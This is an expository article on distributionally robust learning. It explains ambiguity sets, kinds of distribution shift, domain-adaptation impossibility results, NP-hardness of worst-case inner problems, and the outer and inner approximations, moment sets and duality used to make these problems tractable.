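# Tractability assumptions about distribution shift in robust learning

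## Learning against the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust learning trains a machine learning model to do well under the least favourable distribution in a chosen set. Ordinary training makes a model do well on average over the training data, which is enough only if later data resemble them. Later data often differ. For example, a clinic's patients may not resemble those in the original study, or people's habits may change after the model goes into service. Researchers call a difference between the distribution behind the training data and the distribution of the data the model is used on a *distribution shift*.

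The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes a failure at a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had blood from patients but very little from healthy men of the same age, so it used samples from university students as the healthy comparison. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, but it could do so by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, which would be of little use among real patients.

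Robust learning is a way to prepare a model for distribution shift before the shift is seen. This is hard partly for computational reasons. A set of distributions wide enough to hold every plausible shift tends to produce a problem that no known method solves in reasonable time, so researchers restrict the set, the loss or the guarantee they want. These restrictions are the field's tractability assumptions.

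### Average loss and ordinary training

A supervised model predicts a label Y, say a diagnosis, from an input X, say a patient's test results. Write θ for the model's adjustable parameters. The *loss* ℓ(θ; x, y) is a number that measures how bad the model's prediction for the input x is when the true label is y. For a probability distribution Q over pairs of inputs and labels, the *expected loss* is the average loss over pairs that come from Q:

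R(θ, Q) = E[ℓ(θ; X, Y)], where (X, Y) follows Q.

The learner wants this number to be low for future data, but nobody has the distribution of future data. What the learner has is n training examples. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which is the formal name for ordinary training, chooses the θ with the lowest average loss on those examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)].

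The sample average is an expected loss under the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each training example. In robust learning, this distribution is usually the *nominal distribution*, the reference point around which the learner considers shifts.

Most of what follows needs only a small example, a fixed model whose losses on four training points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0. Each point has weight ¼, so the average loss is 0.8. Three of the points have losses below this average, and the fourth contributes 0.5 of the 0.8.

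### The minimax problem

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) puts a whole set of distributions in the place of the single nominal one. The set, written U here, is the *ambiguity set* (many papers say "uncertainty set"), and the learner solves

minimise over θ: [ the maximum over Q in U of R(θ, Q) ].

This is easiest to read from the inside out. The *inner problem*, in brackets, is to find the distribution in U under which a fixed model has the highest expected loss. The *outer problem* is to choose the model, given that every candidate will face its own worst distribution. Writers customarily speak of an adversary who solves the inner problem. Usually no such adversary exists, and the term is only a way to describe the guarantee that if the distribution of future data lies in U, the expected loss cannot exceed the worst case. In their long survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*,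 Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call the inner problem "nature's subproblem" and regard it as the feature that separates DRO from older related methods.

For the four points, suppose the adversary may change only how often each point occurs. A distribution is then four weights q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄, none negative and together equal to one, and the inner problem is to make

0.2q₁ + 0.4q₂ + 0.6q₃ + 2.0q₄

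as large as U permits. At equal weights the sum is 0.8. How much higher could it go if the data shifted? The losses alone do not settle this; the answer depends on what U permits. The adversary might be free to raise one weight at will, or only up to a cap, or might have to move the weights of whole groups together. If the points themselves can move, the four losses change as well, and the weighted sum above no longer covers the problem.

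The outer problem introduces a trade-off between ordinary and worst-case performance. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.9 on every point. ERM selects the first model because its average loss is only 0.8. But reweighting the points cannot change the second model's average, so DRO selects the second model once the adversary can raise the first model's average above 0.9. A learner who gives the adversary too much freedom therefore sacrifices ordinary performance, possibly to protect against shifts that never occur.

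The order of the two choices matters too. In the formula, the learner commits to a model first and the adversary responds. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, an earlier review with the same title, explain the link to game theory. Under suitable conditions, the result is the same if the adversary commits first, and the game has an equilibrium in which neither side gains by changing its choice. The main condition is convexity. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two points on it, so a point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is lowest everywhere. The expected loss is linear in Q, so the adversary's side meets the condition when U is convex, but the learner's side does not for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in θ.

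With four points and fixed losses, the adversary chooses four numbers. When inputs can take a continuum of values, the adversary chooses a distribution over that continuum, so the inner problem has infinitely many degrees of freedom, although only finitely many constraints describe U. Much of the theory that Kuhn and colleagues survey is about *dual reformulations*, which replace this search over distributions with an equivalent search over a few numbers.

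### Between one known distribution and one worst outcome

DRO lies between two older ways to decide under uncertainty. In *stochastic programming*, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, the decision-maker knows the distribution P and minimises the expected loss R(θ, P). ERM does the same with the sample in place of P. Kuhn and colleagues object that in practice nobody knows P exactly, and that even when P is known, the expected loss is a high-dimensional integral that can be very hard to compute.

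Classical *robust optimisation* drops probabilities altogether. The decision-maker lists the outcomes z that could occur and minimises the loss at the worst of them:

minimise over θ: [ the maximum over z in Z of ℓ(θ; z) ].

The argument for optimising against the worst case is that solutions tuned to nominal data can be fragile. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, reports an experiment on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard library of test problems. In 13 of them, random changes of 0.01% to the uncertain data were enough to make the nominal solution violate some constraint by more than 50%. The argument against is that robust optimisation treats very unlikely outcomes the same as common ones, so its solutions can be too cautious to use.

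Rahimian and Mehrotra explain that stochastic programming and robust optimisation are extreme cases of the minimax problem in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). If the set U contains only the true distribution, DRO reduces to stochastic programming. If U contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome, and DRO reduces to robust optimisation.

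The usual starting point of the history is Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, from 1958. A merchant has to order stock before learning the demand, and knows only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of that demand. Scarf looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution that has this mean and this spread. If a unit costs c, sells for p and is worthless when unsold, the answer is

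order = μ + (σ/2) · [ √((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c)) ],

unless the margin is so thin that ordering nothing is safer. With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20, a cost of 1 and a price of 3, the merchant orders about 107. Infinitely many demand distributions fit the description, and yet the worst case comes down to a formula in four numbers. Not many ambiguity sets are so obliging.

Robust optimisation began separately, with Soyster's (1973) *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. Soyster let the coefficients of a problem range over convex sets and required a solution to satisfy the constraints for every value in those sets. For sets of a special form, he reduced the problem to an ordinary linear program. Nemirovski writes that the field ignored the idea for more than two decades, until a revival around 1997.

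Early work on DRO followed Scarf in fixing a few moments, such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so the resulting sets always contain some that a large sample would rule out. In the 2010s Ben-Tal and colleagues, among others, turned to sets that hold every distribution within a certain distance, the *radius*, of the nominal one. At radius zero only the nominal distribution remains, and DRO reduces to ordinary training. The learner can shrink the radius as data accumulate. The name "distributionally robust optimization" also dates from this period. Delage and Ye used it in 2010, and it replaced older labels such as "minimax stochastic optimization".

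Machine learning researchers then found new uses for DRO and unexpected links to existing methods. Several common regularisers, the penalties that discourage extreme parameter values, are DRO problems in another form. Kuhn and colleagues also relate DRO to adversarial training, in which the model is trained on inputs altered to mislead it. In robust statistics, "robust" means nearly the opposite of what it means in DRO. A robust statistician would suspect that the fourth point, with its loss of 2.0, was a recording error and would reduce its influence, whereas the adversary in DRO increases it. However, optimising for the *best* distribution in the ambiguity set instead of the worst recovers many of the estimators of robust statistics.

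### What can change between training and use

An ambiguity set is a claim about which changes are possible, so it helps to have names for them. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors,

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X),

namely how often each input occurs, and how likely each label is once the input is known.

Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to classify cartoons of them. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but a picture of a dog is still labeled "dog".

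*Label shift* starts from the other factorisation, P(Y) · P(X|Y). The proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. This suits cases in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. In an outbreak, more people have influenza, but it produces the same symptoms as before. P(Y|X) also changes, but only because P(Y) does. Suppose 80% of people with influenza cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 1% of people have influenza, about 7% of those who cough have it. If 10% have influenza, the figure is about 47%.

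A *Y|X shift* is a change in P(Y|X), whatever its cause. For example, names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so the right word for the same drink depends on the region. The textbook's term for this is "concept shift". A less visible cause is missing information. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, give the example of medical records that omit diet, exercise and smoking, so two populations with similar records can still fall ill at different rates.

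The last term is *group shift*, in which only the proportions of given groups change and the data within each group keep their distribution. Liu and colleagues construct such a case from US census data on income in California, dividing people into two groups at age 25. The younger group makes up 80% of the training data and 20% of the target data. Because age is one of the model's inputs, this is also a covariate shift. Group shift can instead produce a Y|X shift when the inputs omit the group. Suppose the disease rate is 20% among smokers and 5% among non-smokers, and the records omit smoking but are otherwise alike for both groups. The overall disease rate is 12.5% when the groups are equal in size and 17% when there are four smokers to every non-smoker. A model trained on these records therefore faces a Y|X shift, even though nothing has changed within either group.

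Several of these definitions can be stated compactly using the *density ratio*, the factor by which the shifted distribution raises or lowers the weight of a data point. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) shows that this ratio depends only on the input under covariate shift and only on the label under label shift. If the ratio is a function of the input multiplied by a function of the label, it describes a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. These descriptions assume that the shifted distribution puts no weight where the original had none, which Tasche calls a rather strong assumption. It fails for the cartoons, because reweighting photographs cannot produce a drawing.

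Tasche attributes the popularity of covariate and label shift partly to their intuitive appeal and partly to their "computational manageability". He studies domain adaptation, where the learner has unlabelled inputs from the new distribution and corrects for one particular shift. Manageability matters even more in DRO, where the learner typically has no such inputs and must guard against a whole set of distributions.

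### What counts as tractable

A problem is *tractable* if an algorithm can solve it to a stated accuracy in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Size can mean the number of training points, input features or model parameters, for example. For a problem of size 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰, too many for any computer. We specify an accuracy because the exact optimum may have infinitely many decimal places, so an algorithm can only approximate it.

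A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, such as whether a route below a given length exists. Most researchers think no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved this since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). An algebraic analogue, Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture, was proved on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the conjecture as a long-recognised "warmup" for the original question.

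NP-hardness is a property of a whole family of problems. An NP-hard family probably has no algorithm that is fast on every member, but many members may still be easy, and a narrower family may be easy throughout. Tractability assumptions restrict the problem to such easier cases. In DRO, the outer problem may be hard because the loss is not convex in θ, and the inner one because the worst distribution is hard to find. Nemirovski makes the corresponding point for robust optimisation, where a tractable ordinary problem is necessary but far from sufficient for a tractable robust one. A learner who can easily train a model may still be unable to compute how badly it could do across the set of distributions.

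## Why the possible shifts have to be restricted

There are two separate reasons to restrict the ambiguity set. The first is informational, because good and bad models look alike when the adversary is unrestricted, and we cannot tell from the training data which distributions to exclude. The second is computational, because the inner problem can be NP-hard even when the set is small and sensible. These reasons are easy to confuse because both call for a restriction, but a restriction that makes the guarantee informative can leave the problem intractable, and sometimes makes it harder.

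### The worst case over all distributions

If an adversary can reweight four training points with losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 without limit, it will put all the weight on the fourth, so the worst-case loss is 2.0. Finding this value takes almost no computation, since it is just the largest loss. But it describes the model poorly because it ignores the other three losses. A model with a loss of 2.0 on every point would have the same worst case. The same problem occurs with classification error, where a mistake has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0. The worst case is 1 whether the model gets one of a million training examples wrong or all of them.

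The result is even less useful if the adversary may also choose points outside the training sample. Consider a model that gives each input x a probability p(x) that the label is 1. Its logarithmic loss is −ln p(x) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p(x)) when the label is 0. The adversary can pair any input with either label, so it picks the input where the model is most confident and gives it the opposite label. A model that assigns 99% probability to a label for any input can have a loss of 4.6, and one that assigns 100% can have an infinite loss. The model that assigns 50% for every input has the lowest worst-case loss, ln 2 or about 0.69, so a robust learner would choose it regardless of the training data.

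This extreme is classical robust optimisation, which *Approximation Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Black-Box Distributions* (Linhares and Swamy, 2019) calls "overly cautious". The paper also rejects the opposite extreme of trusting one distribution, because the best decision for that distribution can be arbitrarily bad for a slightly different one. For example, a decision-maker who gives a disaster probability zero will ignore its cost, however large. If the true probability is 0.1%, the expected cost rises by 0.1% of the disaster's cost, which has no upper limit. The learner therefore wants a set of distributions between the two extremes.

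### What the training data cannot settle

Research on domain adaptation suggests that the learner cannot determine the right set of possible shifts from the data. In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution Q. A learner in DRO lacks the inputs from Q, so anything that is impossible in domain adaptation is also impossible in DRO.

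The standard positive result is a bound by Shai Ben-David and collaborators, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents as the cleanest way into the subject. Write err_P(h) for the error rate of a classifier h under P. Let h\* be the classifier in the learner's class with the lowest combined error, λ = err_P(h\*) + err_Q(h\*). Two classifiers may disagree on more inputs under one distribution than under the other, and D is the largest such difference for any pair in the class. Then

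err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + D + λ.

The proof starts from the fact that, under Q, h is wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most D more often under Q than under P, and under P they disagree only where at least one is wrong. So if the training error is 5%, D is 3% and λ is 2%, the error on the new data is at most 10%.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift cannot replace either of the two conditions, small D and small λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates their result that, under covariate shift with only one of these conditions, the error on the new data can exceed one half with a probability above one half.

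A toy example shows why the possible shifts have to be restricted. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and each classifier in the class gives one label below a cutoff and the other label above it. The training inputs are 1 to 50, all with label 1, and the new inputs are 51 to 100, whose labels might be all 1 or all 0. Either way, some classifier is right on every input, so λ is zero, and no input's label has changed, so this is a covariate shift. But the learner sees the same data in both cases and must choose the same model. That model's error rates on the new inputs in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the general result "support mismatch impossibility", because the new inputs lie where the training distribution had none.

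Suppose instead that the training inputs are the odd numbers, all with label 1, and the new inputs are the even numbers, all with label 0. This is again a covariate shift. Any two classifiers disagree on almost the same share of odd numbers as of even numbers, so D is at most 2%. But the condition on λ fails, because no cutoff separates odd numbers from even ones. A learner who has seen only label 1 will naturally answer 1 everywhere and be wrong on every new input. The learner cannot detect the failure in advance, because λ depends on the missing labels.

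These theorems show that bad cases exist, not that adaptation fails on typical data, where it often succeeds. They also show that the restriction has to be assumed, because the training data cannot supply it. Collecting more data may not remove the need for this assumption. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the necessary sample size grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of that sample can be unlabelled, which makes it easier to collect. A recent alternative is *testable learning with distribution shift*, in which the learner may reject the new sample instead of producing a model for it. In DRO, the learner has no new sample to inspect, so it has to commit to a set of possible distributions in advance.

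### Small sets with hard inner problems

The argument from information would hold even with unlimited computing power. The argument from computation applies once the learner has chosen an informative set of distributions. To give a guarantee, the learner must find the worst distribution in the set for a given model, or at least an upper bound on the worst loss. This need not be hard even when the set is infinite, since Scarf's merchant faced infinitely many distributions and needed only a formula.

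Consider an adversary who may move each data point a limited distance. Xie (2019), in *Tractable Reformulations of Distributionally Robust Two-stage Stochastic Programs with ∞−Wasserstein Distance*, describes such shifts with a version of the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In this version, no part of the probability may move farther than the radius ρ. The inner problem then splits into a separate search around each data point:

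worst case = (1/n) · [ highest loss within ρ of z₁ + … + highest loss within ρ of zₙ ].

A search over infinitely many distributions has become n searches in ordinary space, but even one of these may be intractable.

For neural networks, finding the worst perturbation is often intractable. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) considers networks of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The adversary may change each of the m input features within fixed limits, so the allowed perturbations form a box. The paper's lemma states that for some network weights, finding the perturbation with the highest loss is NP-hard, with m as the size of the problem, even though checking that a given perturbation lies in the box and computing its loss are both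 quick.

The proof relies on earlier work by Katz and colleagues, who showed that a quick way to decide whether any perturbation raises the loss to some level b would also solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions with three terms each. Computing the highest loss is at least as hard as deciding whether the loss can reach b, because the highest loss can be compared with b. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to maximise. But k ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states.

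### One reduction in detail

Xie gives a hardness proof that is short enough to follow in full. It concerns two-stage planning, in which a decision-maker commits to a plan, observes an outcome z, and then pays for the cheapest way to adapt. The proof starts from a question that is already known to be NP-hard: does a system of linear equations have a solution in which every unknown is 0 or 1? With one equation, this amounts to asking whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 6 add up to a target such as 9. In symbols,

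3r₁ + 5r₂ + 6r₃ = 9, with each r equal to 0 or 1.

The answer here is yes, because 3 and 6 add up to 9. When there are many unknowns and equations, no known method can solve such problems in polynomial time.

Xie constructs a planning problem in which the cost of adapting to the outcome z = (z₁, z₂, z₃) is equivalent to

C(z) = the maximum of z₁(1 − 2r₁) + z₂(1 − 2r₂) + z₃(1 − 2r₃),

where r ranges over all solutions of the equation with values *between* 0 and 1, fractions included. For a known z, this is a linear program and easy to solve. Now suppose there is a single sample, z = (0, 0, 0), and the adversary may move each coordinate by up to ρ in either direction. For any r, the adversary does best by setting each zᵢ to ρ or −ρ, whichever has the same sign as 1 − 2rᵢ. The worst-case cost is therefore

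ρ · the maximum of |1 − 2r₁| + |1 − 2r₂| + |1 − 2r₃|.

Each term is at most 1, and equals 1 only if its r is 0 or 1. So the worst-case cost is 3ρ if the equation has a 0-or-1 solution, and less than 3ρ otherwise. For a target of 9, it is 3ρ. For a target of 10, which no selection of the three numbers adds up to, the adversary's best choice is r = (0, 1, 5/6), which gives about 2.67ρ. An algorithm that quickly computed worst-case costs would therefore let us answer the original question quickly, whatever the number of unknowns.

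Changing the set's shape can make the problem tractable, but shrinking the set does not, because the hardness proof works for every positive radius and needs only one sample. The cost C is convex in z, so its highest value over the set occurs at a corner, and a box in m dimensions has 2ᵐ corners. If the adversary instead has a single budget ρ for the total movement of all the coordinates, the set is a diamond with only 2m corners, and Xie shows that solving 2m linear programs per sample is enough. For 50 coordinates, this reduces the number of corners from about 10¹⁵ to 100. The box also becomes tractable if the uncertain quantities all affect the constraints in the same direction, because the adversary's best move is then obvious. Sequential decisions can be hard for a related reason, when the adversary's choices in different states depend on one another.

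Some hardness results in this field do not support restricting the shifts. *Chance-Constrained Set Covering with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Shen and Jiang, 2020) studies problems such as where to open medical facilities so that every residential area has one nearby, when disasters may cut the links between them. Both the decisions and the links are binary, and the plan must keep the probability of failure below a chosen level under every distribution in a Wasserstein set. The adversary's search is easy because it only requires counting links. If an area needs one facility and has three open ones nearby, the adversary has to cut all three links. The full problem is still NP-hard, because with one sample and a suitable radius it becomes ordinary set cover, the problem of covering every area at the lowest cost. Set cover is NP-hard even without an adversary, so restricting the shifts would not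 remove the difficulty.

### When a more realistic set costs more

Adding true information to a set can make the inner problem harder, which is part of why the two arguments need to be kept separate. Xie's results on binary quantities show this. If the uncertain quantities affect only the costs and can take any real value, the worst-case cost is tractable for every norm Xie considers. If the decision-maker adds the fact that these quantities can only be 0 or 1, computing the worst-case cost becomes NP-hard in general once the radius is large enough to reach every combination of 0s and 1s.

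Allowing shifts to impossible values can make the solution useless. In one of Xie's experiments, a company chooses among 49 warehouse sites, each either working (1) or out of action (0). A set that allows any real value lets the adversary lower a site's status from 0 to −ρ, where ρ is the set's radius. A plan that includes this site then violates the constraints, so a single disruption in the 100 samples is enough to rule the site out. When each site had a 5% chance of disruption, the solution opened no sites at any positive radius Xie tried. When the status was limited to 0 or 1, it opened five sites for most of these radii. This case remained tractable because all the uncertain quantities affected the constraints in the same direction. The comparison somewhat favors the binary set, because the radii were all below 1, so the adversary could not switch off any site that had worked in the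 sample.

Independence is a clearer case of realism making the problem harder. Often the learner knows that parts of the data do not affect one another, such as the disturbances to separate robots in a team. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) uses this knowledge to build smaller sets. An ordinary Wasserstein set must be large enough to contain the true distribution with a stated probability. For n samples in d dimensions, with d above 2, the usual bound on its radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many samples. If the ten dimensions form five independent pairs, the learner can treat each pair separately. The bound for a pair shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes only about four times as many samples. The resulting set also excludes many distributions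 that the learner can rule out because their components depend on one another.

One difficulty is that the set of exactly independent distributions is generally not convex. Two coins that always land heads are independent, since their results never vary, and so are two coins that always land tails. But an even mixture of the two cases produces either two heads or two tails, so one coin's result determines the other's. Chaouach and colleagues therefore also define a looser set, which separately limits how far each component can move without requiring exact independence. This set is convex and has a dual reformulation for a much wider range of loss functions.

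A convex reformulation can still be very large. To make use of independence, the nominal distribution combines every observed value of each component with every observed value of the others, which gives nᵏ points for n samples and k components. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2025), in *Tractable Reformulations of DRO Problems over Structured Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, give the example of 100 samples and five components, which produce ten billion points instead of 100. Each point adds several variables and constraints to the reformulation, so the more realistic set needs less data but far more computation. This does not prove NP-hardness, because a smaller reformulation might exist.

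To reduce the number of points, they merge nearby ones into clusters. Clustering moves the centre of the set, so the new set may no longer contain the true distribution. To restore the guarantee, they enlarge each component's budget by the distance clustering moved that component. The larger budgets lose some of the precision gained from independence. In a simulated power-supply problem with two components and 20 samples, clustering reduced the 400 combined points to 72. The structured sets still gave decisions that met the supply requirement more reliably than those from an ordinary Wasserstein set of the same radius.

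### Whether hardness matters when gradient methods work

A practitioner might object that there is no need to restrict the adversary for the sake of tractability. The lemma of Sinha and colleagues shows only that the search is hard for some weights, and training may never produce such weights. In practice, researchers look for bad perturbations by gradient ascent, which starts at or near a data point and repeatedly moves in a direction that raises the loss. This is fast and often finds damaging perturbations.

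But a search of this kind does not certify an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose gradient ascent finds a perturbation with a loss of 1.3. The worst case is then at least 1.3, but it might be 1.4 or 5, because the ascent may stop at a low peak and miss a higher one. This asymmetry comes from the definition of NP. One example, checked by computing its loss, is enough to prove that the loss can reach a given level, but proving that it cannot requires ruling out every perturbation in the set. A guarantee against distribution shift requires this second, harder proof.

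Experiments by Sinha and colleagues on the MNIST handwritten digits give the objection some support. They compared gradient heuristics with their own method, which makes the search provably easy for small perturbations of smooth networks. At a small training budget, the condition for this held for 98% of the training images. At a larger budget it failed for more than 10% of them, and they acknowledge that their method is then a heuristic like the others. The heuristics trained with a limit on the change to each pixel did better than this method under the largest attacks. So where no method has a guarantee, a plain heuristic may well be the best choice. But the attacks in these tests also relied on gradients and could have missed a model's weak points, so the measured error rates are only lower bounds on the true worst case.

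One can sometimes prove a weaker guarantee without solving the problem exactly. Linhares and Swamy construct polynomial-time algorithms for several NP-hard planning problems with ambiguity sets, and prove how far each answer can be from the best one. For one version of facility location, the worst-case cost of their solution is at most about 22 times the lowest possible. This bound holds for even the hardest instances, a guarantee no gradient heuristic can provide, but a bound this loose would seldom help anyone choose between two models.

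## Kinds of simplification and the guarantee each leaves

Researchers make robust problems tractable in five main ways. They shrink the ambiguity set, enlarge it to one that is easier to handle, restrict the loss or the class of models, replace the radius with a penalty, or solve the inner problem only approximately. Most of these methods replace the true worst-case loss with a number that is easier to compute. Any guarantee about the original problem then depends on that number never falling below the true value.

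### Inner and outer approximations

An *outer approximation* is a simplification whose answer is never below the true worst case, so the guarantee still holds, although it may be loose. An *inner approximation* is one whose answer may fall below the true worst case, so it gives no guarantee. The names are literal in the simplest case, where the adversary searches a set that surrounds the original one or lies inside it. Many papers call outer approximations "conservative".

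Suppose the adversary may shift a single input feature by any amount between −1 and 1. The model's loss is 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0 at shifts of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.2 and 1, and is linear in between. Gradient ascent from 0 moves left, because the loss rises in that direction, and stops at −0.5, a local maximum where the loss is 0.4. The true maximum is 1.0, at a shift of 1. Gradient ascent is thus an inner approximation, and here it finds a loss less than half the worst case.

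The slopes of the loss give an outer approximation. The steepest rise is 1.125 per unit, between shifts of 0.2 and 1, and no allowed shift is more than one unit from 0. Since the loss at 0 is 0.2, the loss cannot exceed 0.2 + 1.125 = 1.325. Combined with the lower bound of 0.4, this places the worst case between 0.4 and 1.325. Splitting the interval in half narrows this range. The midpoints −0.5 and 0.5 have losses of 0.4 and 0.4375, and no shift is more than half a unit from the nearer one, so the upper bounds for the two halves are 0.9625 and 1.0. The larger bound equals the true maximum. But with m features, halving the range of each one produces 2ᵐ pieces, so the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of features.

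The two kinds of error also affect training differently. Suppose a learner must choose between this model and one with a loss of 0.5 at every shift. Gradient ascent finds a loss of only 0.4 for the first model, so a learner who relies on it picks that model, whose true worst case is 1.0. The upper bound for the first model is 1.325, so a learner who uses upper bounds correctly picks the second. Upper bounds can also lead to the wrong choice. If the second model had a loss of 1.1 everywhere, the learner would still pick it, although the first is slightly better, but would know that the loss could not exceed 1.1. An inner approximation gives no such guarantee, and training against one favours models whose weak points the search fails to find.

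### What happens to the guarantee

Shrinking the ambiguity set gives an inner approximation of the original problem. The guarantee still holds for every distribution in the smaller set, which is enough if the excluded ones never occur. Sometimes shrinking the set leaves the worst case unchanged, because a worst distribution remains in it. For example, suppose p conditions on averages define the original set. *Distributionally robust optimization with polynomial densities* (de Klerk, Kuhn and Postek, 2018) restates a classical theorem that if such a set has a worst distribution, it has one that puts all its probability on at most p + 2 points. The set can then be shrunk to distributions of this kind without changing the worst case.

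Enlarging the set gives an outer approximation, because the adversary keeps all its old options and gains new ones. *A distributionally robust perspective on uncertainty quantification and chance constrained programming* (Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues, 2015) recommends choosing the smallest set that contains the true distribution, at least with high confidence, and leads to a problem that is tractable or has a tractable outer approximation. A needlessly large set can make a safe system look unsafe. In sequential decisions, treating each state separately often enlarges the set.

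Restricting the class of models leaves the guarantee intact, since the learner can still compute the exact worst case for the chosen model, but a better model may lie outside the class. Replacing the loss is safe only if the replacement is never smaller than the original. Classification commonly uses the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − m), where the margin m is positive when the classifier is right. The hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, so an upper bound on its worst-case average also bounds the worst-case error rate.

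The form of the loss can determine whether a problem is tractable. Hanasusanto and colleagues consider an adversary who can choose any distribution on a polytope, a region with flat sides, to make a system violate a safety condition. The adversary needs only one point that violates the condition. A linear program finds such a point when the condition is linear, but the problem is NP-hard when the condition limits a single convex quadratic function, because the function may peak at any of the polytope's corners.

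Replacing the radius with a penalty lets the adversary move any distance but subtracts γ per unit of distance from its objective. Adding γρ to the result gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss within radius ρ, which may be loose if γ does not suit ρ.

Solving the inner problem approximately can give either an upper or a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as the example with the shifted feature showed. An algorithm with a proven approximation ratio gives both. If it always finds a loss at least half as large as the highest one, and losses are never negative, then twice its answer is an upper bound. But combining simplifications can destroy a guarantee. If a learner enlarges the set and then searches it with gradient ascent, the answer may be above or below the original worst case.

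### Moment sets

The standard convenient superset is the *moment set*, which contains every distribution whose averages of certain functions take given values or stay within given limits. Scarf's merchant, for example, knew only the mean and standard deviation of demand. These two numbers are enough to define a moment set, and it contains every demand distribution the merchant might think plausible, as long as they all have that mean and standard deviation.

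In practice these numbers come from data and are uncertain. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, therefore allow the moments to vary. For a single quantity Z with sample mean μ̂ and sample standard deviation σ̂, their conditions are

(E[Z] − μ̂)² ≤ γ₁σ̂² and E[(Z − μ̂)²] ≤ γ₂σ̂².

If the sample mean is 100, the standard deviation is 20, γ₁ is 0.04 and γ₂ is 1.5, the true mean must lie between 96 and 104, and the typical distance from 100 can be at most about 24.5. With several quantities, the same two limits apply in every direction. Delage and Ye show how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set of distributions within these limits contains the true one with any desired confidence. In a portfolio selection test, their method led to better results under the actual distribution of daily returns.

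This confidence applies to the distribution the sample came from. The set contains a shifted distribution only if that distribution's mean and spread also stay within the limits, so a learner who expects a shift has to judge how far to widen the limits. In a small example in *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026), the bound on the probability of a safety failure stayed the same or rose as the intervals for the first two moments widened. The computing time hardly changed, but according to the paper, it is likely to become a problem for larger systems.

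Some information a learner may have about averages is harder to work with, such as how likely Z is to fall in certain regions. Hanasusanto and colleagues report that checking whether any distribution fits two such probabilities can be NP-hard, even when one region lies inside the other. The difficulty arises when the regions' boundaries may touch, so the researchers require regions to be either separate or strictly nested.

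### From a search over distributions to a conic program

Suppose an adversary chooses the distribution of a quantity Z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, to maximize the probability that Z is at least 3. Duality reduces this search over distributions to a search over three numbers.

Let h(z) be 1 when z is at least 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average of h is the probability in question. Now choose a parabola q(z) = a + bz + cz² that is nowhere below h. Under any distribution, the average of h is at most the average of q. Since Z has mean 0 and Z² has mean 1, the average of q is

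a + b·0 + c·1 = a + c,

whichever distribution in the set the adversary picks. Every such parabola therefore gives an upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the parabola with the lowest a + c. The best one is

q(z) = ((1 + 3z)/10)² = 0.01 + 0.06z + 0.09z²,

which gives a bound of 0.10.

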